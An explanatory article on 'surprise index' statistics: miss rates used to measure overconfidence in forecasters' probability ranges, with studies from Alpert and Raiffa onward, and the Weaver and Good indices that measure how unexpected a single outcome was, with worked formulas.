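# Surprise indices: measuring overconfidence and how unexpected an outcome was

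## What the two surprise indices measure, and the first overconfidence results

Two statistics are called the "surprise index". Both compare a probability forecast with what turned out to be true. Researchers use one to measure overconfidence by counting, over many questions, how often the truth falls outside the limits a forecaster gave. The other measures how unexpected a single outcome was, given the forecast.

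Suppose an analyst forecasts the price of natural gas a year ahead and gives a 98% probability to a price between $4 and $9 per thousand cubic feet. The price turns out to be $10. This one miss is weak evidence of how often the analyst's ranges miss, since even an analyst who judges uncertainty perfectly will miss with 2 such ranges in every 100. Measuring how often they miss requires a long record of ranges and outcomes. Measuring how unexpected the $10 price was under this forecast requires only that one outcome, but it also requires knowing how the analyst spread probability over all the possible prices, including those just above $9.

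Counting misses goes back to the Harvard decision analysts Alpert and Raiffa, whose *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* circulated as a draft from 1969 and was published in 1982. The mathematician Warren Weaver devised an index of how surprising a single outcome is. It divides the probability that a forecaster should expect, on average, to have given to whatever happens by the probability the forecaster gave to what did happen, so a large ratio marks a surprising outcome. The statistician I. J. Good generalised the idea. Good's logarithmic index is the negative log probability of what happened, minus the average value of that quantity expected under the forecast.

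Counting misses tests whether a forecaster's probabilities can be trusted, while computing a Weaver index means taking those probabilities as given and measuring how unexpected the outcome was.

### Fractiles, and what to count

A fractile is a value that the unknown quantity has a stated probability of falling below. If a student's .25 fractile for the number of countries in the United Nations is 150, the student thinks there is a 25% chance that the true number is under 150. A .01 fractile of 90 would mean a 1% chance that it is under 90. The .50 fractile is the median, and the true number is equally likely to be above or below it.

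*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher asks for the median first and then for several other fractiles. Five fractiles, such as .01, .25, .50, .75 and .99, roughly describe everything the person believes about the quantity. Alpert and Raiffa called this the method of direct fractile assessments, and they and their colleagues had often used it when advising on real decisions.

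A person is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 80% of the statements to which they give a probability of .8 turn out to be true. Likewise, the true value should fall below their .25 fractile on about a quarter of questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that researchers most often check the calibration of fractiles with two counts.

- The interquartile index is the percentage of true values that fall between the .25 and .75 fractiles. Its ideal is 50%. A lower figure means that the middle of the distributions is too narrow; a higher one means that it is too wide.

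- The miss rate is the percentage of true values that fall outside the most extreme fractiles given. With .01 and .99 as the extremes, its ideal is 2%. This is the surprise index in the overconfidence sense.

If someone answers twenty questions and the truth lies between their quartiles on seven and beyond their .01 or .99 fractile on six, the interquartile index is 35% and the miss rate is 30%. Coverage, the percentage of true values inside the stated limits, is 70%, but the person claimed 98%. Psychologists call this overprecision, meaning overconfidence in the form of intervals or distributions that are too narrow.

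Both counts require a true value that somebody can look up, and it is easy to write a question that lacks one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Alpert-Raiffa Experiment*, a questionnaire from a 2011 course on negotiation, asks for the .25 and .75 fractiles of ten quantities. Most are easy to check, such as the number of UN members or the share volume on the New York Stock Exchange on a particular day. But one is the probability that a large earthquake will strike Los Angeles within thirty years, which nobody can observe, so a teacher could only mark the answers against a published estimate. Another item asks what probability a betting site would show on a given date for a Democratic presidential win, which anyone could look up that day. Because the questionnaire asks for no more extreme fractiles, it yields an interquartile index but no miss rate.

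It isn't clear who first called the miss rate a "surprise index", though the origin of the method is much more certain. Lichtenstein and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks in 1976, as if readers would know it, and credited nobody. They also wrote of "surprises" when describing Alpert and Raiffa's results. The phrase may have come from Alpert and Raiffa, or from the many people who read and cited their draft.

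### The first round: four ways of asking for the limits

A decision analyst often has to ask a manager or an expert for a probability distribution over something uncertain, and the analysis depends on the quality of the answer. So Alpert and Raiffa ran the experiment to find out how well people do this without training, whether their errors follow a pattern, and whether teaching helps.

Their subjects were students in courses at the Harvard Business School who already knew the fundamentals of decision analysis, so ignorance of what a probability distribution is can't explain much of the results. The questions were about almanac quantities, such as American egg production. For each quantity, everyone gave a .25, a .50 and a .75 fractile, plus a low and a high extreme. The wording of the extremes differed between four groups. The percentages and the numbers of distributions below come from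 the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues, and multiplying them gives the counts of misses.

| Extremes the students gave | Distributions | Miss rate | Ideal miss rate | Misses (approx.) | Misses if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .01 and .99 fractiles | 880 | 46% | 2% | 405 | 18 |
| .001 and .999 fractiles | 500 | 40% | 0.2% | 200 | 1 |
| "Minimum possible" and "maximum possible" value | 700 | 47% | none | 329 | – |
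| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" value | 700 | 38% | none | 266 | – |

The last two rows have no exact ideal because the students attached no probability to their limits. "Astonishingly high" might mean one chance in a hundred to one student and one in ten thousand to another. "Maximum possible", taken literally, allows no misses, but people use the phrase loosely. Still, no sensible reading of either wording allows for a miss rate of 38% or 47%.

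If the students had been calibrated, the group that gave .001 and .999 fractiles would have had one-tenth the miss rate of the group that gave .01 and .99 fractiles. Instead, the rates were 40% and 46%. The groups contained different people, which may explain part of the six-point gap, but this could not have masked a tenfold difference.

We shouldn't expect the full tenfold drop from people whose distributions were too narrow to begin with. On a bell curve, the .001 and .999 fractiles lie about a third further from the middle than the .01 and .99 fractiles do. If the students' errors followed a much wider bell curve, moving the limits out by a third would have cut the miss rate from 46% to roughly 33%. It fell to 40%, which corresponds to limits only about 14% wider. By this estimate, the students did widen their limits when asked for more extreme fractiles, but by less than half as much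 as the request required. Most of them probably had a rough sense of where the plausible values ended and wrote down nearly the same limits whatever probability they were asked for. If so, an analyst can't get a range that contains the true value 98% of the time by asking for a 99.8% range.

### How firm the figures are

Yudkowsky (2008), a survey of biases that might distort judgments about global catastrophes, describes the published chapter and mostly agrees with this account. It gives the same 40%, 47% and 38% for the last three groups. It reports 426 misses in 1,000 answers, or 42.6%, for the .01 and .99 fractiles, where the 1976 review has 46% of 880. The review drew on the unpublished draft and Yudkowsky on the chapter printed thirteen years later, so the authors may have changed which answers they counted. Both figures are more than twenty times the ideal.

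The head counts are less consistent, so the percentages are safer to quote. Yudkowsky puts thirty-five students in each of the last three groups. Each student would have had to answer twenty questions to produce the review's 700 distributions, but Lichtenstein and colleagues refer to a set of ten, and 500 isn't divisible by thirty-five.

Moore (2013), in the New Yorker article *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*, says the truth fell inside the students' 98% ranges less than a third of the time. This looks mistaken, because the other two accounts imply 54% and 57%. About a third of the true values fell between the quartiles, so Moore probably mistook the interquartile result for the 98% result.

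### The middle was too narrow as well

Alpert and Raiffa found about twice as many true values outside the interquartile range as inside it, when the two numbers should have been equal. The high miss rate therefore can't be explained only by people failing to imagine extremes, because they also misjudged the bulk of the distribution. Alpert and Raiffa didn't think telling people to widen their interquartile ranges would be enough, because the results varied so much from question to question and from person to person.

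They also tried to correct the students' extreme fractiles. For a few students, on questions about proportions, they fitted a beta distribution (one of a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) to the student's .25, .50 and .75 fractiles. They then replaced the student's extreme fractiles with those from the curve and counted the misses again. If only the extremes had been poorly judged, there should have been fewer misses. Lichtenstein and colleagues report no improvement and conclude that the quartiles were also at fault.

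The results varied greatly with the subject of the question. Two of the ten items asked about the students themselves, such as what proportion of those answering preferred bourbon to Scotch. On those two, 58% of true values fell inside the interquartile range, slightly more than the ideal 50%, and 17% fell outside the extremes. If the 17% covers the same four groups, then about half of the true values on the other eight questions must have fallen outside the extremes. The students were better at guessing the habits of people like themselves than at recalling national statistics. But 17% is still far too many, and since the interquartile ranges on these two items were, if anything, a little too wide, the overconfidence there was mostly in the extremes. Any single miss rate for people in general therefore depends heavily on which questions they were asked.

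### What training did

Discouraged by the first round, Alpert and Raiffa ran three more groups. Each student gave distributions for ten quantities, with .01 and .99 as the extreme fractiles. The students then received a long report on how they had done, an explanation of the results and some pleading. Yudkowsky quotes the best-known line: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" The students then gave distributions for ten new quantities.

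In two of the groups, which Lichtenstein and colleagues report together, the miss rate fell from 39% to 23% and the interquartile index rose from 33% to 44%. In the remaining group, Group 4, the miss rate fell from 21% to 9% and the interquartile index rose from 36% to 43%. Yudkowsky gives overall miss rates of 34% before the exercise and 19% after, which match the review's numbers when the three groups are pooled.

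Some members of Group 4 came from other departments of the university, through a decision analysis course designed for them. Lichtenstein and colleagues say this group changed the most. That is true of the proportional drop in misses, which was more than half for Group 4 and about two-fifths for the other two groups. In percentage points, the other two groups improved more on both measures. Before any training, Group 4's miss rate was already 18 percentage points lower than theirs. That difference is larger than the change training made in any group, and nobody seems to have explained it.

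The improvement should be read cautiously, because the students answered different questions the second time, and the bourbon items show how much a change of question can move the score. The advice also directly targeted the statistic. Anyone who moves the extreme fractiles outwards will miss less often, even without a better sense of what they know. The rise in the interquartile index is somewhat stronger evidence because the slogan concerned only the extremes, though the report the students read covered more of their results.

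These doubts do not change the finding that much overconfidence remained. The students knew decision analysis, had just seen their own errors in detail, and had been told explicitly which way to correct them. Yet in two of the groups, nearly a quarter of the true values still fell outside the 98% ranges. Even in Group 4, which did best, true values fell outside the ranges more than four times as often as the stated probabilities implied.

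## How to take an overconfidence index and read the result

A miss rate depends on the forecaster's judgment and on how the researcher asked the questions, what they were about and how many there were. Published figures that seem to contradict each other often differ in one of these respects.

### Asking for values or for probabilities

Alpert and Raiffa asked their students for fractiles directly. A researcher can instead fix a value and ask for a probability, as in "how likely is it that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973?" After asking this for several population values, the researcher draws a curve through the answers and reads the extreme fractiles off it. Both methods would produce the same fractiles for someone with a settled probability distribution in mind.

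People's surprise index can depend on how they are asked for their estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked groups of seven to nine students about twenty quantities. The group that supplied fractiles missed 34% of the time, while the group that supplied probabilities for five preset values missed only 5%. The ideal was 2% for both. A group that answered in odds also missed 5%, but one that used a logarithmic scale of odds missed 20%, so presetting the values doesn't guarantee a good result.

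Some of the improvement may have come from the preset values themselves. A student who sees five candidate populations for Canada learns roughly where the researcher expects the answer to lie. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman instead argued that people who have to name a value start from their best guess and don't move far enough away from it, which makes their range too narrow. When the researcher names the value, they argued, people start from a probability near 50% and don't move far enough from that, which makes them underconfident. Their explanation can't be complete, because Pitz found overconfidence even when the value was given.

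The philosopher Mandelkern and a co-author think the problem comes from how people interpret the request. In ordinary conversation a guess has to be narrow enough to be useful, and a guest who says they'll arrive "between 5 and 8" doesn't help the cook plan. They cite a study in which people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many were right. The average estimate was six, so these people weren't 90% confident in their own intervals. In another study, 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people named both limits together, and 57% when they named each limit separately. The habit of giving useful guesses may explain the difference between 39% and 57%, but the shortfall from 57% to 80% needs another explanation.

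Small changes in procedure also affect the result. Selvidge got 8% misses by asking for the quartiles before the .01 and .99 fractiles, and 16% by asking for the extremes first. Hession and McCarthy urged their students to check that half the probability lay between their quartiles. Most of those who made a change narrowed the range, and the students missed 47% of the time.

Presetting the values does not always work better. When Murphy and Winkler tried both approaches on weather forecasters, the five who named values for fixed probabilities did better than the four who gave probabilities for fixed ranges. It is safer to compare miss rates only when the researchers asked in the same way.

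### Which questions, and which people

The weather forecasters in Murphy and Winkler's experiments are the best-known exception to human overconfidence. They gave .125 and .875 fractiles for the next day's high temperature, so the actual temperature should have fallen outside their range 25% of the time. It did so 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in another. Forecasters make this judgment as part of their job and learn the answer a day later.

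Expertise alone isn't enough to prevent overconfidence, though. Staël von Holstein had 28 participants forecast temperatures up to five days ahead and rainfall over five days. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimate from the published curves that about 30% of the outcomes fell outside the 98% limits.

Having the relevant data doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Brown gave 31 people the history of each quantity they had to forecast. For the consumer price index in December 1970, for example, they saw every quarterly figure from 1962 to the middle of 1970. The true values still fell outside their extreme fractiles 42% of the time, against a nominal 2%. On eleven of the fourteen questions, using the historical minimum and maximum as the extreme fractiles would have produced no misses. The other three series had moved steadily in one direction, and a simple extrapolation came close to the truth.

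People do better when they know more about the subject. In Pickhardt and Wallace's simulated factory, students' ranges missed the true value 7% of the time when they forecast one day ahead, 24% at two days and 32% at three. The miss rate would have stayed level if they had widened their ranges enough to allow for the longer delay.

### Is it the person, the method or an artefact?

A miss rate can help to rank people who took the same kind of test, but it is a poor guide to how confident they will be when someone asks in a different way. A manager who misses 40% of the time on one test may therefore not be overconfident in general. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2024) had people express their certainty about the same estimate in several ways, including a seven-point scale, a bet of up to a dollar, a 90% interval and a set of probabilities for every possible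 score. In the first experiment, the correlations between these measures averaged about 0.1, compared with 0.46 for simulated people with coherent beliefs and equally noisy answers. People were much more consistent from task to task when the researchers used a single measure, the spread of the stated probabilities.

Much measured overconfidence may come from random error. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) asked why people look overconfident in one kind of study and underconfident in another. Random error can produce both results, even if a person's underlying beliefs are calibrated. Often, when this person says 95%, their belief is nearer 85% and random error has raised the number they report, so fewer than 95% of those statements are true. But if a researcher picks events that really have a 95% chance and averages the person's reports,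 the average will be below 95%, because there is more room to err downwards than upwards.

This is a serious objection to many studies of true-or-false questions, but it is much weaker against miss rates of 40% or more. Suppose a student's considered 98% limits are right, but the student writes each one down with a random error whose standard deviation equals that of the student's own distribution. If the distribution and the errors all follow bell curves, the miss rate rises from 2% to 10%. To reach 46%, the errors would have to be three times as large. If errors of that size affected the two limits independently, the low limit would come out above the high one about one time in seven, which people would surely notice.

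The psychologist Don Moore (2022) argues in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* that overprecision is real and arises because people neglect the many ways they could be wrong. Some of the evidence doesn't use intervals, so confusion about what a "90% interval" means can't easily explain it. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore varied the penalties for guessing too high or too low. When guessing too high is penalized more heavily, a sensible person guesses lower, and the less they know, the larger this adjustment should be. People adjusted their guesses less than their knowledge warranted. Moore and Healy (2008) also found overprecision more persistent than the other common forms of overconfidence, which are overrating one's own performance and overrating oneself relative to others.

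An index can show overprecision without showing that it is irrational. Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that even a rational person won't always be calibrated, so before judging overprecision irrational, a researcher should work out how far a rational person would deviate from calibration on the same test. For example, almost anyone would look overconfident on a quiz full of trick questions, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia.

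### How many questions are enough

When the ideal miss rate is 2%, ten questions give very little evidence about calibration. A calibrated forecaster has an 18% chance of missing at least one, and a single miss gives a miss rate of 10%. Two or more misses are better evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster would have that many only 1.6% of the time. Having no misses is weak evidence of good calibration, because someone who misses 10% of the time, five times the ideal rate, still has a 35% chance of missing none.

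A hundred questions are much better. A calibrated forecaster would have five or more misses only about 5% of the time, whereas someone with a true miss rate of 10% would have that many about 98% of the time. Proving that a forecaster is as good as claimed is harder. Ruling out a true miss rate above 2% with the usual 95% confidence takes 149 questions without a miss.

All this assumes that one miss tells us nothing about the next, and often it does. A forecaster who gives ranges for fifty energy prices on the same day may miss most of them if a war breaks out. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If every pair of results has correlation r, then n questions carry about as much information as

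n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Fifty questions with r = 0.3 give 50 / 15.7, or about three. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/r, which here is 3.3.

The same problem arises when many people answer a few questions. If a hundred people each answer the same ten questions, the researcher has 1,000 distributions, but a misleading question causes many people to miss together. If misses on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, and misses on different questions have none, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 48 independent ones. The large numbers of distributions in the early studies therefore make their miss rates look more precise than they are. Adding questions is usually better than adding people, unless the aim is to compare people.

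### Counting width as well as misses

A forecaster can get a miss rate of zero by saying that every price will lie between zero and a trillion dollars. A forecaster can even look perfectly calibrated without knowing anything. In the discussion under Mandelkern's essay, the co-author points out that someone who has to give ten 90% intervals can make nine absurdly wide and one deliberately wrong, which produces the one miss in ten expected of a calibrated forecaster.

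Much of the improvement from training may also come from wider ranges, as with Alpert and Raiffa's students. Schaefer and Borcherding's 22 students cut their misses from 39% to 12% over four sessions with feedback. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested what such a gain consists of. They gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts a three-to-four-hour commercial course. Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% intervals for city populations and answered true-or-false questions about them, stating their confidence in each answer.

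The course made the analysts much less overconfident on the intervals, which on its own would have looked like a clear success. On the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident to begin with, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly taught people to be less confident, whether or not they needed to be.

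The interval score deals with the problem by penalizing width as well as misses. Let α be the probability that the forecaster places outside the interval, which is 0.02 for a 98% interval. The score is the interval's width plus, if the true value falls outside, 2/α times its distance from the nearest endpoint, and lower scores are better.

Suppose two analysts give 98% intervals for a quantity that turns out to be 130. The first gives 80 to 120, which is 40 wide and misses by 10, so it scores 40 + 100 × 10 = 1,040. The second gives 50 to 200, which contains 130, so its score is just its width, 150. If the quantity had been 110, the first interval would have had the better, lower score, 40 compared with 150.

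The multiplier of 2/α means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their limits honestly. Raising the upper limit of a 98% interval by one unit always adds one point to the penalty, but it removes 100 points if the truth lies beyond the new limit. If the forecaster thinks that has a 1% chance, the expected reduction is also one point, so moving the limit either way gains nothing. This holds exactly at the forecaster's .99 fractile, and the same reasoning applies to the .01 fractile at the other end.

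The interval score is in the units of the question, so an average over dollars and kilometres is meaningless unless the answers are rescaled first. With 98% intervals, one bad miss can outweigh dozens of good answers. The miss rate is worth reporting alongside the score, because a poor interval score doesn't show whether the ranges were too narrow or too wide.

### Comparing results at different confidence levels

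The widening factor estimates how much wider the intervals would have to be to reach their stated coverage. This puts results from different confidence levels on the same scale, which is useful when it isn't obvious which result is worse, such as missing 61% of the time with 80% intervals or missing 46% of the time with 98% intervals.

The calculation assumes the errors follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the interval. A miss rate of 46% then means that 23% of true values lie beyond each limit. This puts the limits 0.74 standard deviations from the centre. The limits of a true 98% interval lie 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. Dividing 2.33 by 0.74 gives a widening factor of about 3.1.

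| Who gave the intervals, and how | Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa's students, .01 and .99 fractiles | 98% | 54% | 3.1 |
| Alpert and Raiffa's students, .001 and .999 fractiles | 99.8% | 60% | 3.7 |
| Brown's subjects, with historical data | 98% | 58% | 2.9 |
| Study cited by Mandelkern, both limits together | 80% | 39% | 2.5 |
| Seaver and colleagues' students, fractiles | 98% | 66% | 2.4 |
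| Study cited by Mandelkern, one limit at a time | 80% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Seaver and colleagues' students, probabilities | 98% | 95% | 1.2 |
| Murphy and Winkler's forecasters, two experiments | 75% | 73% and 79% | 1.0 and 0.9 |

By this measure the 80% intervals were somewhat less overconfident than Alpert and Raiffa's 98% intervals, even though they missed more often.

Intervals that are the right width but in the wrong place also produce a high widening factor. If 98% intervals have the right width but their centres are all 1.5 standard deviations too low, about 20% of true values will fall outside them, and the formula will give a factor of 1.8. The remedy is to shift the intervals up rather than widen them. Counting the misses above and below separately shows which fault is present, because intervals that are too narrow produce misses on both sides, while here almost every miss would be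 above the upper limit.

The bell curve is also doubtful. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, describe large sets of past measurements and forecasts in which extreme errors were far too common for a bell curve. They model this by treating the true standard deviation as a multiple of the reported one that varies from case to case. If errors follow a bell curve and the standard deviation is accurate, 5% of results fall more than two standard deviations from the forecast. In their model, about 25% do for physical and environmental measurements, and almost 50% for projections of population and energy use. If errors behave like this, a widening factor calculated from 50% intervals will be too small for 98% intervals.

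In December 2025, the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed that people widen their own ranges by a set factor. A person first writes down a best guess and a reasonable range, without trying hard to hit any particular probability. Gelman supposes that this range will contain the truth about a third of the time, as the interquartile ranges of Alpert and Raiffa's students did. On a bell curve, the limits of a 50% interval are 1.56 times as far from the center as those of a 33% interval, so the person multiplies the range by about 1.5 and treats the result as a 50% interval. Multiplying that by 3 gives a 95% interval. For quantities that can't be negative, the person multiplies on a logarithmic scale.

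Gelman tried this on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady. The first range was 20,000 to 100,000 yards, which the method widened to 13,000 to 150,000. The answer was 89,214, which the first range already contained.

If experts start from an uncorrected guess, nobody widens the same range twice. Lichtenstein and colleagues recount that in 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage worried that an expert who suspects someone will correct their answers may start adjusting them in advance. But a fixed factor of 1.5 can only be right on average. Murphy and Winkler's forecasters didn't need it, and Brown's subjects needed a much larger one.

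### Testing the experts

Scientists who report error bars make the same kind of claim as Alpert and Raiffa's students, and their claims can be tested against later measurements. Henrion and Fischhoff did this in 1986 for physical constants such as the speed of light. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a new result lay more than 2.3 of the old result's standard deviations away from it. On a bell curve this should happen 2% of the time, but it happened between about 10% and 40% of the time.

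The low end of that range may indicate less overconfidence than it seems to, because new measurements have errors too. If the new measurement is only as precise as the old one, and both sets of error bars are accurate, 10% of new results will fall outside the old limits. The 2% standard applies only when the new measurement is much more precise, as it often was. A rate of 40% is still too high to explain with accurate error bars.

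Lichtenstein and colleagues defined the surprise index, and ten years later Henrion and Fischhoff applied it to published measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter mistakenly say that Henrion and Fischhoff "introduced" it.

If experts can be this overconfident, someone who needs their advice might want to test them first. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a procedure for doing this, called the classical model. Each expert gives three fractiles, typically .05, .50 and .95, for the quantities of interest and for calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the researchers do or will learn them during the study.

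*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which applied the model to foodborne disease, describes the two scores each expert receives. Statistical accuracy is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With twenty questions, such an expert should expect about one true value below the .05 fractile, nine between the .05 fractile and the median, nine between the median and the .95 fractile, and one above the .95 fractile. The score falls as the actual counts move away from this pattern. Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, so vague answers score lower. It changes slowly, and a twofold difference between experts is large, so an expert can't easily make up for poor accuracy by being precise.

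The researchers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, but give no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. They then use these weights to combine the experts' distributions for the quantities of interest.

Performance weighting can give very few people most of the influence over the result. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered fourteen calibration questions before estimating the risk that patients would die within thirty days. Only two, both surgical residents, had accuracy scores above 0.05 (0.53 and 0.32), and together they received 93% of the weight. The estimated risks for the different patients ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights.

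Fourteen questions are few for this kind of decision. Suppose an expert gives limits at .05 and .95 for each question. One true value falls below the lower limit, one falls above the upper limit, and the other twelve split evenly around the expert's medians. The accuracy score is then about 0.97. One more value outside the limits can lower the score to 0.57 and reduce the expert's weight.

Even so, evidence in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) suggests that asking experts for distributions is worth the trouble. Cooke found that experts' single best guesses contain so many extreme errors that their average may never settle on a stable value, and that adding experts makes the average worse. When the experts gave probability distributions instead, adding experts improved the panel's accuracy, and weighting them by past performance improved it further.

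## How to measure how unexpected one outcome was

A bridge player is dealt 13 of the 52 cards. There are about 635 billion possible hands, each with a probability of about 1 in 635 billion. Nobody finds the result astonishing, because one of those hands was certain to turn up. Weaver used this example in 1948 to argue that an outcome is surprising only if it is both improbable and much less probable than the alternatives.

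### The Weaver index

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities in the forecast, and p is the probability it gave to what happened, the Weaver index is

S = (p₁² + p₂² + …) / p

The numerator of S is the expected probability of the outcome, which is the average of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the possible outcomes, weighted by those same probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening and a 95% chance of not happening. The numerator is then 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. If the event happens, S = 0.905/0.05 = 18.1. If it doesn't, S = 0.905/0.95, or about 0.95.

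When all outcomes are equally likely, S is 1 whichever occurs, so every bridge hand has an index of 1. The blog post *A surprising result about surprise index* contrasts this with the number of legs on a person picked at random. Nearly everyone has two, so finding two legs gives an index of about 1, and finding any other number gives a large index.

Weaver couldn't work out the sum of squared probabilities for the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. Redheffer solved it in 1951. *On Surprise Indices Related to Univariate Discrete and Continuous Distributions* (Ghosh and Cooper, 2023) gives the sum as e^(−2λ) I₀(2λ), where λ is the expected count and I₀ is a Bessel function, which most spreadsheets can compute. If a forecaster expects four factory accidents in a year, the sum is 0.143. The probability of exactly ten accidents is 0.0053, so if ten happen,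 the index is 0.143 / 0.0053, or about 27.

### Forecasts of continuous quantities

A price or a temperature can take any value in a range, so each exact value has probability zero. Good therefore replaced probabilities with densities, meaning probability per unit of the quantity. The index is then the expected density under the forecast divided by the density at the value that occurred.

For a normal forecast (a bell curve) this has a simple form. Let σ be the standard deviation and z the number of standard deviations between the mean and the outcome. The density at the outcome is

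exp(−z²/2) / (σ√(2π))

Squaring the density and integrating over all values gives the expected density, 1/(2σ√π). Dividing this by the density at the outcome cancels σ and leaves

S = exp(z²/2) / √2

Good's logarithmic index starts from the negative log density at the outcome, which is ln(σ√(2π)) + z²/2. Under the forecast z² averages 1, so the expected value is ln(σ√(2π)) + 1/2. This expected value is the entropy of the forecast. Subtracting it leaves

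(z² − 1) / 2

Sandia (2022), a report from the US national laboratory, gives an entropy of 1.41894 for a standard deviation of 1 and 3.02838 for a standard deviation of 5, both of which match the formula. Wider forecasts have higher entropy because they spread the probability more thinly. Subtracting the entropy removes that effect, which makes outcomes comparable across forecasts of different widths.

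| Distance from the mean (z) | Chance of an error at least this large | Weaver index | Logarithmic index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.71 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 32% | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 2.326 (the .01 or .99 fractile) | 2% | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 64 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 2,108 | 7.5 |

The Weaver index uses the ordinary mean of the probabilities or densities, while the logarithmic index is the log of the same ratio with a geometric mean in the numerator. Using other averages in the numerator gives a family of indices. Each average is found by raising the probabilities to a power u, averaging them and taking the u-th root. The Weaver index has u = 1, and the geometric version is the limit as u approaches 0. Good's 1956 paper deals with several normally distributed quantities at once. Its formulas are worth checking against the one-page correction, Good (1957), *Corrections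 to "The Surprise Index for the Multivariate Normal Distribution"*.

### Averaging over many forecasts

The logarithmic index is a quantity minus its expected value, so it averages zero in the long run if the forecaster's distributions are right. Comparing the average with zero therefore tests calibration using the whole distribution, whereas the miss rate uses only the extreme fractiles.

Suppose the forecasts are normal, but the errors are k times as spread out as the forecaster stated and are centred b stated standard deviations away from the forecast. The average index is then (k² + b² − 1)/2. A forecaster whose distributions are centred correctly but half as wide as they should be (k = 2, b = 0) will average 1.5. A forecaster whose widths are right but whose forecasts are all 1.73 standard deviations too low will also average 1.5. The 46% miss rate of Alpert and Raiffa's students implied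 k = 3.1, which would correspond to an average of about 4.3 if b = 0.

Luck matters less here than with a 2% miss rate. If fifty normal forecasts are calibrated and independent, their average will exceed 0.175 only 5% of the time. Correlated errors make large averages more common.

However, an average of zero doesn't prove that a forecaster is calibrated. If one forecast in five is half as wide as it should be and the other four are twice as wide, the errors cancel exactly. And someone who answers every yes/no question with 50% gets an index of zero whatever happens.

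The Weaver index can't be averaged in this way. For a normal forecast it grows as exp(z²/2), exactly as fast as the probability of such an outcome shrinks. Each equal step into the tail therefore adds the same amount to the expected value, so the total is infinite. In a real record, one or two extreme outcomes would dominate the average. For yes/no questions the expected value is finite, but it varies with the forecast, so there is no single benchmark. A calibrated forecaster would average 1.81 on events given a 5% chance and 1 on events given a 50% chance.

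### Grouping and scale

Suppose the bridge player picks up all thirteen spades. If the forecast lists every hand separately, the Weaver index is 1, as it is for any other hand. If the forecast lists only two outcomes, "thirteen spades" and "any other hand", the index is about 635 billion. The logarithmic index rises from 0 to about 27. Both forecasts give thirteen spades the same probability and differ only in how they group the other hands. Anyone can make an outcome look surprising by choosing the groups after seeing it, so the forecaster needs to fix them beforehand.

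With continuous quantities, the choice of scale causes a similar problem. Converting dollars to cents, or Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect the index. Ghosh and Cooper list this as a conjecture, but it follows from the formula, because the conversion multiplies the expected density and the density at the outcome by the same factor. Taking logarithms, however, can change the index. Suppose the forecast for ln X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X turns out to be e², or about 7.4. On the log scale z is 2, so the Weaver index is 5.2. On the original scale, the expected density is 0.362 and the density at e² is 0.0073, which gives an index of 49.6. The original scale spreads the same probability over more units at the high end, so the density there is lower. The logarithmic index also changes, from 1.5 to 3.5, although it averages zero on either scale if the forecast is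 right.

The choice can matter for an ordinary forecast. The analyst gave a 98% probability to a gas price between $4 and $9, but the price was $10. If the forecast was a bell curve for the price itself, with 1% beyond each limit, the Weaver index is 142. If it was a bell curve for the logarithm of the price, with the same limits, the index is 52 when calculated on the log scale and 87 when calculated in dollars.

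In *Optimality and computations for relative surprise inferences*, Evans, Guttman and Swartz (2006) found that at least one way of applying Good's approach has the same difficulty, because its answers depend on the scale. In one of their examples, someone initially considers all success rates equally likely, then sees five failures in five trials. The rate with the highest probability density is then zero. But if the person works with the tenth root of the rate, the density is highest at 0.828, which corresponds to a success rate of about 15%.

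They fix this by dividing the density after seeing the data by the density before. A change of scale multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Stern and Pereira, in *Bayesian Epistemic Values*, use a more general version that divides by a reference density, usually one representing little or no information. For a gas forecast, the reference might be the distribution of past price changes. The result depends on which reference is chosen. Stern and Pereira consider independence of scale essential, but they quote the statisticians Box and Tiao, who thought that some problems have a natural scale and that insisting on independence in those cases gives inappropriate answers.

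### What one high value justifies

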